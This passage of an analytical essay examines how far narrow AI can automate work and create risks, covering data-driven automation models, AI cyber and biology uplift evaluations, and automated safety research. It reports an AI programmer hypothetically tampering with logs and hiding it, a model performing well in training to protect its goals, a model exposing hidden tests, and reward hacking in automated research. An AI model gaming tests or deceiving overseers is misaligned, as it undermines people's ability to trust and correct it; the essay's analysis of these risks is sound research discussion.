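If η is 0.2, for example, σ can be as high as 5. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep producing the ones with little data, so data on them keep accumulating. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement. If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation can stall. Investment then goes to the tasks machines already do well, which produces more data on those tasks and leaves the others short of data.

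A low σ therefore makes partial automation less valuable in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, but in this model it helps automation eventually become complete.

Data from one task often help with others. Farboodi and colleagues show that if useful data can spread from every task to every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation eventually follows whatever the value of σ, though it may take a very long time. A core of closely related tasks can advance quickly while producing data that are mostly useful only within that core. We would expect roughly this pattern if progress in coding helps with contracts but not with plumbing.

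The last tasks go slowly even when full automation is certain. When σ is below 1/η and the total stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η)),

where t is time. Halving the human share requires machines that are about twice as productive at the tasks on the margin. If η is 0.2, this takes 32 times as much data. Output grows in the meantime, so collecting the data takes 16 times as long instead of 32. If the human share fell to 10% after ten years, it would reach 5% after 160. Many of the last tasks stay with people because people are cheaper, even though machines could do them.

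Investment in more machines changes the picture. Farboodi and colleagues find that growth then becomes explosive within a finite time, although wages stop rising.

Full automation in this model requires machine productivity to rise without limit as data grow. The error floors on many learning curves give reason to doubt that it would. Farboodi and colleagues themselves call it a substantial assumption that economic productivity rises in proportion to the fall in a model's statistical error. For a task with a high error floor, machines might never become cheaper than people.

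The loop also needs someone to record the work. A nurse's conversation with a patient produces no training data unless somebody records it, and many patients would object. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, developers have to hire experts to create examples. Farboodi and colleagues expect this "cold start" problem to be temporary, but the shortage of robot data shows how hard it can be to solve.

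### The fixed cost of training

A task may also stay with people because it isn't done often enough to repay the cost of training a system. Suppose a factory pays 10 cents for a person to inspect each part. A vision system would do it for 1 cent but costs $90,000 to train. The factory breaks even at a million parts. With ten million parts it saves $810,000, and with 100,000 it loses $81,000, though the system works equally well in both cases.

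In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) build this fixed cost into a model of computer vision in the United States. They estimate the costs of training and use with scaling laws from an experiment in which they adapted an AI model to particular tasks. They project that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will have adopted computer vision by 2035. Scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people.

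This projection covers one technology and depends on computing prices continuing to fall. Cost is a bigger obstacle for narrow systems than for general-purpose models, because a small firm may only need to write instructions for a general-purpose model. Drexler's development services would lower the cost of narrow systems too, but someone would still have to collect training data, such as pictures of a particular factory's defective parts.

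### Does AI lose its advantage on long-term goals?

Some work is done on a large scale but offers little to learn from, because nobody can tell for years whether it went well. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, divide goals on this basis. A bridge design or a piece of software is a short-term goal because people can judge the product on its own merits, however long it took to make. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives.

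Barak and Edelman use this to argue against the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could overpower humanity. Such systems would face people equipped with powerful short-term AI, so the fear is justified only if there are several key fields where AI without long-term goals can't be powerful. They make six claims that cast doubt on this condition.

| Claim | Reason |
|---|---|
| Better information processing helps less as the horizon grows | The world is chaotic, so beyond some point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb |
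| People may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system | Researchers already reuse parts of trained networks, and checking a solution is easier than finding it |
| Data and computing power may limit performance | A system could not then improve itself without limit just by rewriting its code |
| The training signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer | If any step can lead to a dead end, few long attempts succeed |
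| Some powerful systems will train on short-term objectives | Predicting the next word is one, and it has already produced very capable models |
| Such training won't reliably produce long-term goals | A long-term goal would have to help with the short-term objective |

The first claim matters most for automation. As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. If reasoning ability decided success in long-term roles, we would expect companies to choose leaders from the very top of the range.

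The same data also support the opposite conclusion. Executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. A company can also gain a long-term advantage without predicting anything more than three months ahead. If its decisions made it grow 1% faster each quarter, it would be nearly 50% larger after ten years than an otherwise identical rival.

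The claim about training signals has weakened. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers have since found ways around the problem, such as lengthening tasks gradually, and models now do long software tasks. But software comes with tests that provide a training signal, and there is no comparable evidence of progress in corporate or national strategy.

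The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that long-term goals could emerge even in systems that are poor at long-term planning. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer by rewarding good results, and the system learns to get them by tampering with logs and user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the system to stop. That could produce an honest system, or one that cares about what people will find out later and hides its tampering better. Christiano guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind.

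Christiano also described a second route, in which a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training because poor results would lead training to change that goal. Good performance on short tasks therefore doesn't prove that a system has only short-term goals. He put the chance that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes at about 25%.

Edelman answered that the first route requires companies to ignore the danger Christiano describes. He added that the second would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat the argument, since even a few powerful systems without long-term goals could help people. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help, but said developers might be unable to tell which systems had long-term goals.

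METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed hidden tests to raise its score, which supports the first step of Christiano's story but isn't evidence of long-term goals. His reply weakens Barak and Edelman's reassurance about safety more than their forecast about work, because AI could be far more useful for engineering than for running a company and still acquire unwanted goals while learning to engineer.

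### Three conclusions and their assumptions

These arguments support three conclusions about automation without general intelligence, and each rests on different assumptions.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains where results are easy to check | Checks capture most of what people want, attempts are cheap, and there is enough work to repay training | Systems that exploit the checks, or costly human review of everything they produce |
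| Slow gains elsewhere | Useful data accumulate slowly, skills carry over only partly, and learned judges stay unreliable | Strong transfer from text and maths, or judges that people can trust |
| A limit on total output | People still do some essential tasks, and other work can't make up for them | Machines that take over the last tasks, or tasks that substitute for one another more easily than expected |

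The conclusion about checkable domains has the best support, because AI has already made large gains in contest maths and coding. Slow gains elsewhere are less certain. Gains have been similar across office jobs, so the division between easy and hard tasks may matter less for written work than Acemoglu supposed. It probably matters more for physical work and for decisions whose results take years to appear.

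Output would be limited even if AI progressed quickly. If AI did all cognitive work perfectly tomorrow, hospitals would still need people to lift patients and cities would still need people to lay pipes. Large gains in one domain also don't imply fast overall growth. Software, for example, is only about 2% of GDP.

It will also be hard to tell from economic statistics whether the limit is permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%.

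## Which risks can arrive without general intelligence?

A narrow AI system can be dangerous if it is good at a harmful task, or at the steps that people find hardest. Weak links can limit an attack, as they can limit the economy, because an attacker has to complete every essential step. The attacker may need little skill if AI can do all the steps, but help with most of them may achieve little if one still requires a person with practical training. Every step of a cyberattack can take place on computers, whereas making a biological agent requires laboratory work.

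### How cyber and biology differ

The comparison below comes from reasoning about the tasks, not from measurement.

| | Breaking into computer systems | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | A program can confirm within seconds that an attack on a test machine worked | Results can take days or weeks, and a failure may not show what went wrong |
| Practice | Developers can copy and reset a test machine thousands of times | Each attempt uses up materials and someone's time |
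| Data | Code and descriptions of known flaws are text, much of it public | Written methods leave out much of the manual skill |

Both kinds of work can involve long chains of dependent steps, so the horizon separates them less than checking and data do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures cyber ability with tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. To measure how long the tasks take people, AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes tasks that take experts 16 minutes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

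AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and a February 2026 estimate that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The faster rate means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

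Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the best models. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

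AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second network, where no model had succeeded before. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A failed attempt has no consequences in such a test, while a real defender might notice it and shut the attacker out.

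### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Language models also do very well on written biology questions. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researcher helped run a trial testing whether novices could turn such knowledge into laboratory results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped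 laboratory, without instructions or a teacher, to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
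| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the primary outcome could easily have been due to chance, and only the last result in the table is statistically significant. Still, the group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. Using a statistical model chosen after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

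The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

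Some findings may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any language model, perhaps because a video can show what good technique looks like. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, all of which would make success harder in a real project. But newer models and more practised users might do better. The trial is weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

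AI helps novices much more on tasks they can do at a computer. Scale Labs, which helped run the study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), says that novices with language models consistently did better than novices with internet search, and better than trained experts on several benchmarks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

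Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Without a comparison group, such a finding can't show what AI contributed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

### Biological design tools

Chatbots mainly threaten to lower the skill needed for known biological work, while biological design tools could let skilled people make things that nobody has made before. These tools are narrow systems that predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones, and many learn from archives of sequences and structures, as AlphaFold did. A tool that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a harmful one, even if the system has no goals and doesn't understand what it is doing.

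The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes steady improvement in biological AI tools rather than a sudden leap. RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool from the University of Washington, combines abilities that used to require several specialised models, runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor, and is free to download. Large biological models still do worse than single-purpose tools on some tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be, and still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses.

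As in drug discovery, someone still has to make and test the molecules that a design tool proposes. Automated laboratories could speed this up. In one project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The experts NTI interviewed said such laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet handle the variety of work a human researcher does. NTI expects systems to emerge in two to five years that continuously design molecules, test them and retrain on the results. It warns that these systems may remove the need for laboratory expertise.

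General-purpose models are making specialised tools easier to use. A coding agent can install a design tool and run it from plain-English instructions, although NTI notes that safeguards often block legitimate research too. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both judged that their newest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but couldn't match an expert's help in developing novel weapons capable of causing catastrophe.

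Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences by comparing each order with a list of known threats. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would make screening compulsory. NTI reports the concern that a design tool could produce a dangerous sequence too unlike the listed threats to trigger a match. Current proposals therefore recommend exploring ways to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

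### Will AI automate capability research before safety research?

A system that could only do AI research would be narrow, but it could produce more capable systems of every kind. In Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 of 25 AI researchers interviewed in 2025 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The 25 may be more worried than their colleagues, because 182 people received invitations and some participants had already published on the subject.

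One risk is that AI might speed up research into making systems more capable before it speeds up research into making them safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A capability researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. An alignment researcher, who tries to make AI systems act as people intend, wants to know whether a model will behave badly after release. Releasing a dangerous model to find out would be reckless, so the researcher has to use proxies such as honesty tests and judge how much they reveal.

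Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If they all share one flaw, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research done by AI may contain more shared flaws, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. They also argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that a model is safe even if no AI system had tried to deceive them.

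Some safety research does have clear scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

1. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem, starting from a survey of earlier research.
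2. Each agent proposed a training method, and a monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and checked that its general abilities hadn't dropped significantly.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean, across tests, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average, so the agents had a reason to improve on every test.

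For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing their own methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven problems, the human ideas were also easier to beat because none improved every safety test without harming general ability.

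Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit.

The study supports the claim that AI can automate safety research once someone has built good tests, but it doesn't show that AI can discover which problems need tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They also caught reward hacking in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

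Open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

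The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

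Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which makes the contrast more informative. The model succeeded at safety research that had a score but failed at AI research that didn't. This suggests that what matters is whether a program can score the research or it needs judgement, and both capability and safety research include some of each. Safety research will probably fall behind capability research if more of it needs judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. How far behind is unclear, partly because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their progress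 comes from improving scores rather than open-ended research.

### Narrow tools instead of general agents

Some people want developers to build powerful narrow tools and avoid general agents. Drexler's AI services are an early version of this idea. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for building tools that stay under human control instead of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but wouldn't act on goals of its own. It would have limited agency but very broad knowledge.

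Narrow tools could provide many of AI's benefits with less risk of people losing control. AlphaFold only outputs protein structures, so it cannot deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer. A limited range of inputs and outputs also makes a system easier to test. Narrow systems have already produced large gains in structural biology, driving and weather forecasting.

Keeping a tool narrow does little to stop people from misusing it. Someone planning an attack can use a protein design tool even though the tool can't plan the attack itself. People can also connect a narrow tool to a general agent, as biologists already do with coding agents, and the combination is no longer narrow.

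Another difficulty is that general-purpose models already do much of the work that narrow tools would have to take over. The models AISI tested on cyber tasks were general-purpose. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing it, so a developer would struggle to remove the dangerous ability without making the model a worse programmer. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, specialises in life sciences but can also coordinate more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, so it is neither clearly narrow nor clearly general-purpose.

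Commercial pressure also favours agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that can act will outcompete those that only advise, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive. A company that built only narrow tools could lose customers to one that didn't, so the proposal probably needs rules that bind every leading developer.

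Developers can also restrict who uses a dangerous ability, whether the system is narrow or general. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to approved organisations, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners. According to NTI, there were reports within days of Anthropic's announcement that unauthorised people had gained access to the model.
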